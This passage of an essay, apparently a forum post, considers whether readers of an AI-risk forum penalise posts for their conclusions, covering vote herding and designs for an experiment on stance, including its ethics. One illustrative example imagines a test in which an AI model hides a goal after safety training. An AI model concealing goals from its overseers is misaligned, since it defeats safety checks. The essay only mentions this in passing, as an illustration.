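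The effect of early votes doesn't inherently favour either side. If the first readers of an optimistic post happen to like it, their upvotes should help it just as they would help a pessimistic one. Dissenters suffer only if their early readers are more hostile than their later ones would have been, or if people correct unfair downvotes less often when they disagree with the text. The topic may also matter. On the news-sharing site, upvotes led to more upvotes under politics, business, and culture and society, but not under economics or IT, and an argument about AI doom could belong to either group.

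Since 2013 Reddit's moderators have been able to hide the scores of new comments for a while to reduce bandwagon voting. LessWrong could do the same, but this wouldn't help a comment the site had already sorted to the bottom of the page.

### The missing experiment on stance

In all these experiments, researchers changed the votes or comments around a text but not its argument. Testing whether readers penalize a text for its conclusion would require randomly assigning them to read one of two versions of the same argument that reach opposite conclusions.

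Most essays can't reach the opposite conclusion without changing their arguments, so it would be easiest to start with an argument that depends on one fact. For example, both versions could describe the same test of whether an AI model keeps hiding a goal after safety training, with the same method and caveats. In one version, the model hides the goal in 80% of trials and the writer concludes that catastrophe is more likely than he had thought. In the other, it does so in 20% of trials and he concludes that catastrophe is less likely.

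The researchers couldn't post both versions on the live site, because readers would notice. They would need to write many such pairs and flip a coin to choose which version of each to publish, using new accounts, similar titles and similar times of day. If scores have a standard deviation of 50 and the penalty is 10 karma, they would need about 390 posts on each side, or around 780 in total, more than the 507 that a user counted on the whole site in one month. Bouchard's idea that a popular author should argue against imminent AI under a pseudonym would take less work, but it changes the author's name and position together. *Identity effects in social media* (Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues, 2023) found that the name matters by itself, in an experiment that randomly showed or hid authors' names on a news site.

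The live version would also be hard to justify. University ethics boards approved the Reddit and Facebook experiments even though users didn't know they were taking part, but a single vote wastes nobody's time. Hundreds of posts with invented results would mislead people about a subject they consider a matter of life and death, and some would spend hours writing replies. The accounts would break LessWrong's rule against sockpuppets unless the moderators, who are among those accused of bias, agreed to them. Once the researchers revealed the deception, readers might suspect that any unfamiliar optimist was another fake, which would hurt the people the study was meant to help.

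Branwen argued that his deception was harmless because the authors had volunteered and the coin flip gave them no expected loss of karma. His readers hadn't volunteered, though, and they would be the main subjects of an experiment on stance.

Researchers could avoid most of these problems by using a private copy of the site. LessWrong users could agree in advance to read and vote on posts for a study, and learn its exact purpose afterwards. Each would see one version of each argument, without the author's name. Hundreds of people could vote on the same pair of versions, so the study would need far fewer texts. Researchers could also vary the starting score that participants see, and check whether people are less willing to correct an unfair downvote on a text they disagree with.

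They should ask participants beforehand how likely they think catastrophe is, because this helps with the problem that one version may just be better written. Suppose the average ratings out of 10 come out like this:

| Readers | Pessimistic version | Optimistic version | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pessimists | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| AI optimists | 6 | 6 | 0 |

If both groups favour their own side equally, the pessimistic version is better by 1 point, the average of the two gaps, and each group adds 1 point to the version it agrees with. If one group is more biased than the other, this calculation gives the wrong answer, so the researchers would also want ratings from people with no settled opinion.

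People who know their votes are being studied will probably vote more carefully than usual, so a private test could underestimate the bias. An experiment on the live site could test one part of the question, the effect of a title that gives away the conclusion. Authors who sincerely doubt the case for doom could write their posts as usual and flip a coin to decide whether the title states the conclusion or only names the subject. Nobody would have to pretend to believe anything, but the organisers would have to recruit enough optimists who still want to post on the site.
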